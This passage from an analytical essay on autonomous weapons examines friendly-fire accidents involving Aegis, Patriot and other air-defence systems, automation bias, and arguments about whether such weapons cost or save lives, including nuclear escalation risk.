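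The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. Aegis tracked each aircraft and displayed its course, speed and altitude, but it could not identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had to. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, used the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony to work out how the crew misidentified the airliner.

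The crew first labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", as their instructions required for aircraft coming out of Iran. An operator then sent it an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. He saw a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used and announced a possible F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had left his equipment set to the area around the airfield, so the answer may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis itself recorded only a different code, one that airliners use.

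With about three minutes left, an officer told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but held back because his ship had not detected the radar signals he would expect from a fighter. Meanwhile, the crewman who kept the others informed about aircraft called out, and eventually shouted, that this one was descending and speeding up, although the screen in front of him showed it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the warning on without checking his own screen. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he testified. When Rogers decided to fire, the airliner was about nine miles away, above 12,000 feet and still climbing.

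Anyone in the control room might have stopped the attack by reading the altitude and reporting it. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft and judged it no threat. Some of his crew were yelling that it was a commercial flight, but he had turned his attention to another aircraft. As a safeguard, Aegis would not assign a guidance radar to the missiles until an officer authorised it. The officer kept pressing the wrong buttons while the missile operator repeated the request more than 20 times. This step ensured that someone with authority wanted to fire, but it did not require him to check the target again.

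Medical experts who advised the investigation suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, meaning that people who expect an attack reject information that does not fit. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on the software's design, including a display that showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. The senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's findings disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have determined the decision, while General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Both accepted that Rogers had acted reasonably given what his crew told him.

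The aircraft was climbing inside its normal air corridor, but the public at first got the crew's version. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had announced that the aircraft was diving outside the corridor. Without the tapes, this mistake might well have gone uncorrected.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot, an American system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles, shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its task there was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

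At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They got no answer to their identification friend or foe (IFF) query and fired, and the Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly. The time and date come from the Ministry of Defence's inquiry report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004); Scharre gives the date as 24 March.

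The inquiry found several faults. The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because of a power loss that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries but lacked the codes for the simpler, unencrypted kind that every coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had to relay messages through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

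The crew broke no rules and followed their Army training, which was to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

After this the Army kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic launches. On 2 April a battery detected what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. According to Scharre, the track was false, probably the result of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the system from standby to ready, to prepare for a possible launch. But the battery was in auto-fire mode, so this was the same as ordering it to fire. The operator either did not know this or had forgotten. A missile launched at the false target and hit an American F/A-18 fighter nearby, killing the pilot. Investigators never established why it hit the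 fighter, though the missile's own seeker may have found the aircraft after launch.

A person was formally in the loop when the battery shot down the Tornado. With the F/A-18, the operator seems to have believed that he was in the loop when he was only on the loop, and he had already lost his chance to object by pressing one switch. The new standby rule was meant to prevent automatic launches, but it worked only if the operator remembered which mode came next.

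### Two error rates from one war

The Patriots engaged 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were allied aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were friendly fire. Army investigators called this rate unacceptable. Ding's figure of 3 in 12, or 25%, is less accurate because it includes an incident in which an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery and no Patriot fired.

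The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the American defence secretary, used a different denominator, the "millions" of possible observations. About 60 Patriot batteries were in the field while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft), which gives 2.46 million pairings of a battery with a flight. This is only a rough measure of exposure, since no battery could detect every flight but each could check a nearby aircraft many times. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists 54 batteries, which makes little difference to the estimate.

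The same two mistakes therefore work out at about 1 in 5 engagements, 1 in 20,500 sorties or 1 in 1.2 million pairings. All three figures are correct. They differ so much because there were thousands of friendly aircraft in the sky for every enemy missile. Let F be the number of friendly sorties, f the chance that a Patriot shoots down the aircraft on any one of them, and E the number of enemy missiles that the Patriots engage. Then:

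Share of engagements that hit friends = (F × f) / (F × f + E)

In Iraq, F × f was 2 and E was 9, so 2/11 of the engagements, or about 18%, were mistakes. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had engaged them all, the share would have been 2/902, or about 0.2%. If Iraq had fired none, it would have been 100%. The Patriots' chance of shooting down any given friendly aircraft would have been the same in each case.

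The 18% figure is useful to a crew about to fire. In conditions like those of 2003, nearly one launch in five will be at a friendly aircraft, which is a strong reason to spend some of the available minute looking for other evidence. The figure is a poor guide to how well the Patriot would do in another war. The rate per sortie is better for that and for comparing air defences. If planners expect ten times as many flights under similar conditions, they should expect about 20 friendly aircraft to be shot down, however many missiles the enemy fires.

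Two shootdowns are too few to estimate either figure precisely. Standard 95% confidence intervals run from about 2% to 52% for the share of engagements, and from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700 for the rate per sortie. These ranges also assume that the risk stayed the same, which is doubtful because the Army changed its procedures between the two accidents.

The Defense Science Board concluded that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control and repairing the encrypted IFF, which had performed badly in many exercises. The board said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the IFF.

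A more cautious crew may wait too long to be sure of its target and let a real missile through. The Patriots intercepted at least eight of the nine missiles, and probably all of them, and those missiles killed no one. In 1991, as Ding recounts, a single missile killed 28 American soldiers after a Patriot failed to stop it.

### The gun at Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007 South African soldiers were practising with eight anti-aircraft guns at the Lohatla training centre in the Northern Cape. The guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, and fired at targets on the ground. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others went on firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung left and fired along the row. Lekota, the defence minister, told parliament that one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007). No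 one could have reacted in time once the gun began to turn. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

Officials concluded that software did not cause this accident, though people who worry about robotic weapons often bring it up and the technology outlet ITWeb had run a story headed "Did software kill soldiers?" The gun could run in an electric mode, in which a computer keeps the barrels within set limits, but that day the crews were using the manual mode and were supposed to clamp the barrels in position. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that the board of inquiry found a broken connection between the gun's hand-drive selector and the gearbox that turns the gun. The army then examined its 48 guns of this type and found sheared pins in ten. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

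The police also ruled out human negligence and software as causes. Richard Young, a defence technology executive quoted in *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008), disagreed about the negligence. He thought nobody had fitted the end-stops, metal blocks that keep a gun from turning outside its permitted arc. He was not on the inquiry, but his point is plausible because a physical stop works even if the gearbox or the computer fails.

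The Lohatla accident shows how quickly a powerful weapon can kill when it fails, and how a fault can go unnoticed in a whole stock of weapons. Two days earlier, another battery had done the same exercise, and each of its eight guns had fired at least 500 rounds without trouble. The accident is not evidence that an automated weapon will choose the wrong target, because the gun didn't select a target.

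### The USS Gettysburg and the war with Iran

American forces have kept losing aircraft to their own side since 2003, even though air defences have improved a great deal. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was helping to protect an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea from drones and cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel movement. The cruiser also carried Aegis. Its crew mistook two American F/A-18 fighters, returning to land on the carrier, for cruise missiles. The two airmen in one fighter ejected just before a missile hit it, and both survived. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other fighter, whose crew had been ready to eject.

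The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the Navy's investigation. The ship's IFF had been failing on and off, and the crew on watch did not know it was down. The data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions had also degraded. The ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the attack so that a helicopter could land. It had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had not helped plan that day's air operations.

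Investigators still judged that the captain was wrong to fire, given the information he had. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy mentioned a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people around the captain did not challenge the mistake hard enough. The Navy later found the IFF software problem on other ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

Nobody acted quickly, even after the first missile hit. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

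The 2026 war with Iran produced a case that at first looked similar. On the morning of 2 March, local time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests missile batteries on the ground. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter, who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was thought responsible. In June, Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) reported three Iranian airmen's claim that their raid had caused the confusion.

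The Iranians had an obvious reason to claim credit, and CENTCOM would not comment on the Kuwaiti aircraft while the investigation was open. But if the magazine's account is right, pilots shot down more friendly aircraft in one morning than the Patriots did in the whole invasion of Iraq. One incident can't show how often pilots make this mistake, but it is a reason to question the assumption that automation causes these accidents.

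### When a person approves the mistake

The table leaves out the Kuwaiti case, since an automated weapon probably did not cause it.

| Accident | What the machine did | What people did | Could anyone have stopped it? | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Tracked the airliner correctly | Misreported its altitude and fired | Yes, by reading the screen | 290 |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Took an aircraft for a missile | Approved the launch | Yes, probably by waiting | 2 |
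| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Tracked a phantom missile and fired | Made the system ready | Yes, by leaving it on standby | 1 |
| Lohatla, 2007 | Broke and swung round | Resumed firing after a repair | Not once it had swung | 9 |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Had a faulty IFF and data link | Took fighters for missiles and fired | Yes, by checking further | 0 |

Automation bias, the tendency of operators to accept a machine's output without checking it, explains only some of these accidents. It best explains why a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado. Army researchers who studied the Patriot crews wrote of an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation", and an internal investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". The Vincennes crew made nearly the opposite mistake, since they believed one another over an accurate display. Training operators to be more suspicious of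 machines might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the airliner.

The British findings suggest that the Tornado was lost through a common-mode failure, in which one fault weakened all three safeguards: the computer's classification, the IFF and the human operator. Scharre describes these safeguards as separate and independent, but the computer treated a missing IFF answer as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so the dead transponder helped to produce the wrong classification. The crew then saw a missile symbol on the screen and an unanswered query, both signs of a hostile missile. A working encrypted IFF would have prevented the classification and the launch.

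How much safety a human adds depends on whether that person has information besides the machine's own label. The chance of a wrong attack is the chance that the machine picks a wrong target, multiplied by the chance that the person approves that wrong target. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine is wrong once in 1,000 times. A person with a separate source of information who catches nine out of ten errors reduces the rate of wrong attacks to 1 in 10,000. If the person sees only the machine's label and catches one error in twenty, the rate is still about 1 in 1,050. An official who uses the operator's usual error rate to estimate the risk in this second case will make human approval look much safer than it is.

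So how well a person can check a weapon's target depends on what he can see. The American crew who steered their bomb away from a Serbian church in 1999 could see the church on camera. The Patriot crew saw only a symbol, had a minute to decide, and had been trained to act on the symbol. Adding an approval button lets the operator decide whether to attack but gives him no new evidence about the target.

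A person can still help after the first mistake, even if he approved it. Defense One notes that Patriot operators could physically disable the system to prevent more shootdowns. This advantage is smaller in practice than it sounds. On the Gettysburg, people were making the decisions, and the ship still fired at a second friendly aircraft before it stopped. But after the Tornado shootdown, the Army changed its procedures across the whole force. Keeping a person in the loop is better justified as a way to limit the number of wrong attacks than as a way to prevent the first.

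The Vincennes accident caused 290 of the 302 deaths in the table, even though the machine's data were right. Taking people out of the decision might still not have prevented it. Aegis could not recognise an airliner, and the crew had entered this one as an assumed enemy, so an automatic system following the same instructions might also have fired, perhaps sooner. Rogers at least hesitated at 20 miles. The tapes cannot show what an automatic mode would have done, because that depends on the rules it would have been given.

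The evidence also makes human operators look worse than they are, because inquiries investigate wrong attacks. When a crew doubts a target and holds fire, there is usually no inquiry. If operators rejected 99 of every 100 mistaken targets, the official record would mostly cover the one they attacked. The cases prove that human approval can fail and explain how, but nobody can calculate from them how often it succeeds.

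### From air defences to drones

Patriot and Aegis followed rules that people had written, which limits what we can learn from their accidents about drones that use neural networks. The British inquiry could identify the criteria that had caused the Patriot to classify a Tornado as a missile, and engineers could then tighten them. A neural network has no written criteria to tighten, so engineers who retrain it after a mistake may not know whether they have removed the cause. The Patriot's error rates also do not apply to a drone, which has different sensors and targets.

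The arithmetic of the Patriot case applies to other automated weapons too, because it doesn't depend on the kind of software. Engineers designed the Patriot for heavy missile attacks, but the Army used it where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. A tank-hunting drone sent into a town would face the same label shift, meaning a change in the proportion of targets to non-targets, because civilian vehicles would far outnumber tanks. The drone also couldn't use identification friend or foe (IFF) queries, as air defences do, because family cars don't carry the transponders that let airliners and military aircraft reply, though even those sometimes fail.

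The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot battery thought a missile or a fighter was about to kill them, and they had at most a few minutes to prevent it. A drone hunting for vehicles should do better in one respect, because it has nobody on board to protect. Its developers could program it to break off whenever the match is doubtful, even if that means losing the drone or missing a target. Armies may not accept this, particularly with single-use drones, which are wasted if they don't attack.

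Drone accidents will also be harder to investigate. The Vincennes survived and kept its tapes, so Fogarty could show that the airliner was climbing. A single-use drone destroys much of its own record when it explodes, and one without a radio link, like the drone in Zaporizhzhia, cannot send a copy beforehand. An army that wanted to learn from such failures would need the drone's makers to build in a way to save the data, and to do so before the first accident.

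## Whether autonomous weapons would cost more lives than they save

A weapon that sometimes kills the wrong people can still save lives if the soldiers and weapons it replaces would have killed more of them. It can also save soldiers by keeping them away from the fighting. The accident record can't disprove either point, because nobody knows what people would have done in the machines' place. The most serious objection is that the lives saved in each war would matter little if autonomous weapons made wars more common or a nuclear war even slightly more likely.

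### The soldier in the comparison

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case for autonomous weapons. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argues that a robot could behave better in battle than soldiers do, though he does not claim that it could behave perfectly. He relies heavily on a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Surgeon General's office. About 10% of them reported mistreating noncombatants, and 17% thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

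The 10% figure is less damning than it looks, because "mistreating" included kicking someone or damaging property when it wasn't necessary. The answers about reporting matter more, because if about half of the troops might keep quiet about a comrade who killed a civilian, official records will understate soldiers' misconduct, and a closely monitored machine will look worse by comparison than it should.

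In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier. He takes an example from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Human Rights Watch thinks a person would recognise the fear and the game, while a machine might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it. Heller makes the scene more realistic. The soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die, there is fighting all around him, and the children are fifteen. To hold fire, he has to read the mother's face correctly, realise that the children are playing, conclude that they are no threat and lower his weapon in time. Heller thinks the soldier is very likely to get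 at least one of these steps wrong.

The experiments Heller collects support him. In a combat simulation, a quarter of 2,000 American soldiers fell short of the Army's lowest qualifying standard of 23 hits on 40 targets. In a Norwegian study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody had positively identified as combatants. In another study, soldiers were 16% more likely to shoot at a target by mistake after 49 minutes of a demanding mental task. Researchers also showed Patriot operators simulated aircraft that gave mixed signs of being friend or foe. False information misled the operators more when it came early, because they stuck to their first judgement.

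This is good evidence that soldiers make mistakes and that combat makes them worse, but the experiments tested only people, so they don't show that machines make fewer. Heller admits that autonomous weapons may not yet follow the laws of war as well as soldiers do, and that nothing guarantees they ever will. He expects them to overtake soldiers because the technology is improving and people are not.

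Machines can also make some of the errors on Heller's list. One of his examples is a hypothetical commander who destroys a white Jeep with a black roof because it matches an intelligence report, without asking how many other cars in the area look the same. A tank recogniser makes much the same mistake in a town full of civilian cars. An autonomous weapon, however good, would also destroy the wrong building if people ordered it to. In 2015 American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan and killed dozens of civilians, after taking a common type of arch as a sign that the building was a Taliban base.

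Armies now use software to help choose targets, which also makes it harder to find a purely human record to compare machines with. Marijan writes in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that an American strike on a girls' school in southern Iran this year killed at least 157 people, most of them students. Most of the blame has fallen on human error, according to Hehir (2026) in *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*, but an error blamed on a person may be partly an error by a program.

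Arkin's best argument is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who isn't sure whether a man is armed may die if he waits, so he has a reason to shoot first. A robot can wait, move closer or let the man destroy it. It feels no anger or desire for revenge, and it could report war crimes by the soldiers beside it, which might deter some of those crimes.

A robot will hold fire when in doubt only if somebody writes the software for it and an army accepts that it will miss some targets as a result. Arkin (2015) lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the problems that researchers still have to solve. He supported a moratorium on developing and deploying such robots until those problems were solved, and said he would accept a ban if the robots could not reduce civilian deaths. He would use them only alongside soldiers, in wars between states rather than against insurgents,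 and for narrow missions such as clearing rooms or guarding the demilitarised zone in Korea. His argument is a good reason to do research on cautious robots, but it does little to justify cheap drones programmed only to recognise targets.

### Whether armies would reject a bad weapon

Kyle Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit and has written several essays against campaigns to ban these weapons, expects armies themselves to screen out many error-prone weapons. He argues that a machine they judge good enough to replace soldiers will probably be at least as good as soldiers at avoiding mistakes. No army wants a machine that shoots its own troops, so the machine must be able to tell friendly uniforms from enemy ones. Bogosian infers that it could also tell enemy uniforms from civilian clothes.

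Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose office at the Pentagon rewrote Directive 3000.09, has long held a similar view. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016), he thought armies were very unlikely to use autonomous munitions unless they were demonstrably better than semi-autonomous ones. He repeated the point in a March 2026 interview (Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*), saying that "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries", because soldiers' lives depend on them. He finds the ethical case against an autonomous weapon unpersuasive if it hits its target more reliably than a tired 18-year-old and a person remains responsible for using it. He is not very worried about a rogue swarm of American drones, and worries more about senior leaders who know little about AI and trust its advice too much.

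Armies do have this incentive, but it protects their own soldiers much better than it protects civilians. An army can keep its troops out of an area, give them transponders or tell the weapon where they are, but it can't do the same for civilians on the enemy's side. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia was unlikely to meet a Russian soldier so far from the front, so it could serve its army's purpose without being able to recognise one. The incentive doesn't always protect an army's own side either. The US Army took the Patriot to war in 2003 although exercises had shown that its identification system worked badly.

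In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) says it is easier to imagine proving that a weapon can accurately attack ships or aircraft than proving that it can judge whether a person is a combatant. His rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the better autonomous weapons are likely to work. If so, testing will reassure an army most where there are the fewest civilians to protect.

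### Two deaths against two and a half

Bogosian tries to estimate how many lives automation saves. His example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that American warships have carried since 1980 to shoot down missiles and aircraft at close range. An operator normally controls it but can switch it to an automatic mode if more threats arrive than one person can handle. Bogosian counts two accidental deaths caused by the Phalanx.

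Against these he sets the gunners the navy would otherwise have needed. Four American ships with Phalanx guns have had fatal incidents: the Stark, hit by a missile in 1987; the Cole, bombed by suicide attackers in 2000; and the Fitzgerald and the John S. McCain, which both collided with merchant ships in 2017. In all, 71 of about 1,000 crew members died. The ships had nine Phalanx guns between them. Bogosian supposes that the navy would have needed eighteen manual guns to replace them, with two gunners each, so there would have been 36 more people aboard. If they had died at the same rate as the rest of the crew:

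36 × 71/1,000 ≈ 2.5 expected deaths

On this estimate, the Phalanx led to slightly fewer deaths, two rather than two and a half. Bogosian included only ships on which people died, which is fair because extra gunners on a ship that lost nobody would have added no deaths to the total.

His guess about the number of gunners is a bigger problem. If one manual gun replaced each Phalanx, there would be 18 extra gunners and about 1.3 expected deaths, so the Phalanx would have caused more deaths than it prevented. Two accidental deaths are also too few to settle the question, since at 95% confidence they are compatible with a true average of about 0.2 to 7 over the same period.

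The gunners would have been in danger simply because they were on board, so saving their lives also has little to do with letting a machine choose targets. Any machine that let a ship sail with 36 fewer people would save as many lives, even if it did only kitchen work. A gun that sailors fired by remote control could save almost as many gunners while leaving each decision to fire with a person.

Bogosian leaves out the main benefit of the Phalanx's automatic mode, which is that it can stop missiles that people would be too slow to stop. Horowitz notes that the Phalanx has recently protected ships from Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. The attack on the Stark killed 37 sailors, and stopping even one attack like that would outweigh everything Bogosian counts, so the Phalanx has probably saved more people than it has killed.

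The Phalanx's record is a poor guide to what a drone would do over a town. The operator can override the Phalanx, crews use its automatic mode only when they are under heavy attack, and civilian aircraft rarely approach a warship as fast as a missile does. Bogosian doesn't say how many hours the guns have spent in automatic mode or how many harmless aircraft came within range during that time, and both figures would be needed to estimate an accident rate that applied elsewhere.

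### How many more wars it would take

A common worry is that governments will start more wars if they no longer have to bury soldiers. Bogosian's second calculation asks how many more it would take to cancel out the benefit. Let c be the share of a war's deaths that are civilian. If machines replaced every soldier on both sides, only the civilian deaths would remain. If the number of wars were then multiplied by k, total deaths would be k × c times what they were before. They would rise only if:

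k > 1/c

If half of those who die in wars are civilians, wars would have to more than double for autonomous weapons to cause more deaths than they prevent. If three-quarters are civilians, an increase of more than a third would be enough. Bogosian thinks either increase is unlikely, because governments have many other reasons to avoid war. His figures for past wars show how much the threshold varies.

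| War | Civilian share of deaths | Total deaths rise if such wars multiply by more than |
|---|---|---|
| Falklands, 1982 | 0.3% | About 300 |
| Donbas, from 2014 | 25% | 4 |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 40% | 2.5 |
| Kosovo, 1998–99 | 73–84% | 1.2 to 1.4 |

The algebra is right, but it depends on machines replacing the soldiers on both sides. In many recent wars, a rich country has fought insurgents who could not have afforded such machines. Bogosian's own figures for deaths in the whole Iraq War are 4,800 from the American-led coalition, 35,000 Iraqi combatants and 100,000 Iraqi civilians. If machines had replaced every coalition soldier and nothing else had changed, 135,000 people would have died instead of 139,800. If such wars then became 3.6% more frequent, as many people would die as before.

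Bogosian's calculation also assumes that each war stays as deadly for civilians as before. Suppose half of the dead are civilians, and that wars last longer when no soldiers are dying and kill 50% more civilians each. Total deaths would then rise once the number of wars had grown by a third, rather than doubled as in Bogosian's version. If the machines were precise enough to halve civilian deaths in each war, the number of wars would have to quadruple. Bogosian accepts that civilians may bear most of the harm once deaths from disease and displacement are counted, which means a smaller increase in wars would be enough to raise total deaths.

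Autonomous weapons could also cause more deaths by making wars more frequent. Bogosian points out that machines cost money, so governments won't treat losing them as free. In an earlier model, which assumed that half of the dead would be civilians, he found that total casualties would rise only if the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines made up more than a third of a war's cost to a government. He thought casualties could either rise or fall. Heller defends the weapons but considers the risk of more wars the most persuasive objection to them, and thinks they will almost certainly make it easier for democracies to go to war. Voters also dislike killing foreign civilians, so he expects that a weapon that spared civilians would remove another reason for restraint.

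Heller replies that the same objection applies to high-altitude bombers and even sniper rifles, and that a ban would force a country like Ukraine to risk soldiers in its own defence. These are good reasons to hesitate over a ban, but they don't settle whether autonomous weapons would raise or lower the number of deaths. Either is possible, and Bogosian is most convincing about wars between two well-equipped armies that fight away from cities.

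### When a small nuclear risk outweighs the soldiers saved

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, has an argument that could make all these sums irrelevant. Suppose N soldiers would die in a war that people fight, and M people would die if it led to a nuclear war. Let Ph be the chance of that happening with human soldiers and Pa the chance with autonomous weapons in their place. Expected deaths are then:

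With soldiers: N + Ph × M

With machines: Pa × M

Subtracting one from the other, the machines cost (Pa − Ph) × M − N additional lives. This is above zero, meaning that they kill more people than they save, when:

Pa − Ph > N/M

The institute prints the difference, in slightly different notation, as (Pa − Ph) × (M − N), which does not follow from its own terms. Under that formula, any increase in the nuclear risk counts against the machines, no matter how many soldiers they save.

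For example, suppose the conventional war would kill 50,000 soldiers and the nuclear one 4 billion people. The break-even increase in the chance of nuclear war is 50,000 divided by 4 billion, or 1 in 80,000. If autonomous weapons raised the chance by one in a million, they would cause 4,000 deaths on average and save 50,000 soldiers, a net gain of 46,000 lives. The printed formula would wrongly give a loss of about 4,000. If they raised the chance by one in a thousand, they would cause 4 million deaths on average, far more than the 50,000 they would prevent.

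Correcting the algebra therefore barely weakens the argument, because 1 in 80,000 is a very small increase. Assuming a less deadly nuclear war would change the result more. If the war killed 10 million people, the break-even point would be 1 in 200.

Bogosian answered that about 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states, and that if automation prevented a quarter of these deaths, it would save some 650,000 lives over thirty years. The institute had put the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades at between 0.5% and 20%, with 1 to 7 billion deaths. If the chance rose by a tenth, from 10% to 11%, and the war killed 4 billion, expected deaths would rise by 40 million, about sixty times the number of lives Bogosian hoped to save. At the institute's lowest figures, the chance would rise from 0.5% to 0.55% and expected deaths by 500,000, slightly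 fewer than the lives saved. Bogosian thought that an increase of a tenth was too pessimistic, but he conceded that the risk of nuclear war seemed much more important than some of the direct effects he had counted.

By the same arithmetic, if autonomous weapons reduced the chance of nuclear war by 1 in 80,000, they would save 50,000 lives in addition to those of the soldiers. So the argument depends on whether they make nuclear war more or less likely, which this calculation can't determine.

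### Whether autonomy makes escalation more likely

The best experimental evidence so far suggests that governments show more restraint after losing an uncrewed machine than a crewed one. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) asked national security professionals to respond to the shooting down of an American military aircraft. The scenario was the same for everyone, except that some were told the aircraft was a drone and others that it had a crew. Those who had lost a drone showed more restraint.

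Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) describes the 2017 games, in which 28 people with military experience formed seven teams. Three teams had lost a crewed aircraft, so the other four had lost a drone. With so few teams, even if all three crewed-aircraft teams had escalated and all four drone teams had held back, random assignment alone would produce that split one time in 35.

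In June 2019, for example, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive drone, at a time of high tension, and no wider war followed. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes this to the fact that nobody was on board. That is plausible, but no one can know whether a wider war would have followed if the aircraft had carried a pilot.

But Lin-Greenberg, in *Game of Drones*, concludes, much as Leys does, that using machines makes clashes more frequent as well as less intense. Whether this raises or lowers the total risk of a major war depends on which effect is larger. If clashes became three times as common and each was half as likely to grow into a war, the risk would rise by 50%.

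These studies are about remotely piloted drones, which a person still controls, and they show how a government might react to losing a machine. The Future of Life Institute is more worried about machines that fire on each other, or on a crewed ship, too quickly for an officer to intervene. A government that has just lost 200 sailors is unlikely to react more calmly because the attacking aircraft had no pilot aboard.

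The evidence on this question is thinner and more worrying. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) call for armies to assess how new systems might cause escalation and to run more wargames. According to RAND's description of the findings, speed can cause unintended escalation, and so can machines' failure to understand situations as people do. Wargames are better at showing how people react to a machine's mistake than how often machines will make one, because the designers have to choose that frequency themselves. They also couldn't detect a change of 1 in 80,000 in the chance of nuclear war.

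The risk must also depend heavily on the weapon. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* argues that second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, matters most. A drone that hunts tanks near the front does little to threaten that capability, but a fleet of autonomous vessels that could find and sink missile submarines might threaten it a great deal, and could tempt a government to use its missiles before it lost them. The institute's argument is therefore a strong reason to keep autonomous weapons away from nuclear forces and from tense encounters between nuclear powers, but a much weaker reason to object to guns that shoot down missiles, which the institute does not want to ban.

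### What a fair comparison would have to measure

An experiment could test the narrower question of whether soldiers or autonomous weapons make more mistakes. Researchers could show soldiers and a weapon's software the same scenes, with the same mix of fighters, civilians and friendly troops, and record when each would fire. The police and military studies that Heller cites use a similar method, in which people decide in a moment whether a man is holding a gun or a tool. The soldiers should be tired and under pressure, as in war, and the software should face smoke, jamming and an opponent trying to fool it. A third group should use the software with a person approving each attack, since an army can choose that as well.

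The researchers would have to count wrong attacks per civilian encountered as well as per attack, because the Patriot's record shows how much such rates can differ. They would also have to count the enemies that each group missed, since a machine that never fired would harm no civilians but would be useless to an army. And they would need to check whether the software's mistakes came all at once, because an average would hide a fault that made every copy fail on the same day.

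Testing whether an autonomous weapon wrongly attacks fewer civilians than soldiers do would require many encounters. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack one civilian in 1,000 and the weapon one in 2,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 47,000 encounters for the soldiers and as many for the weapon. A simulator could provide these, but the result would be only as accurate as the simulator.

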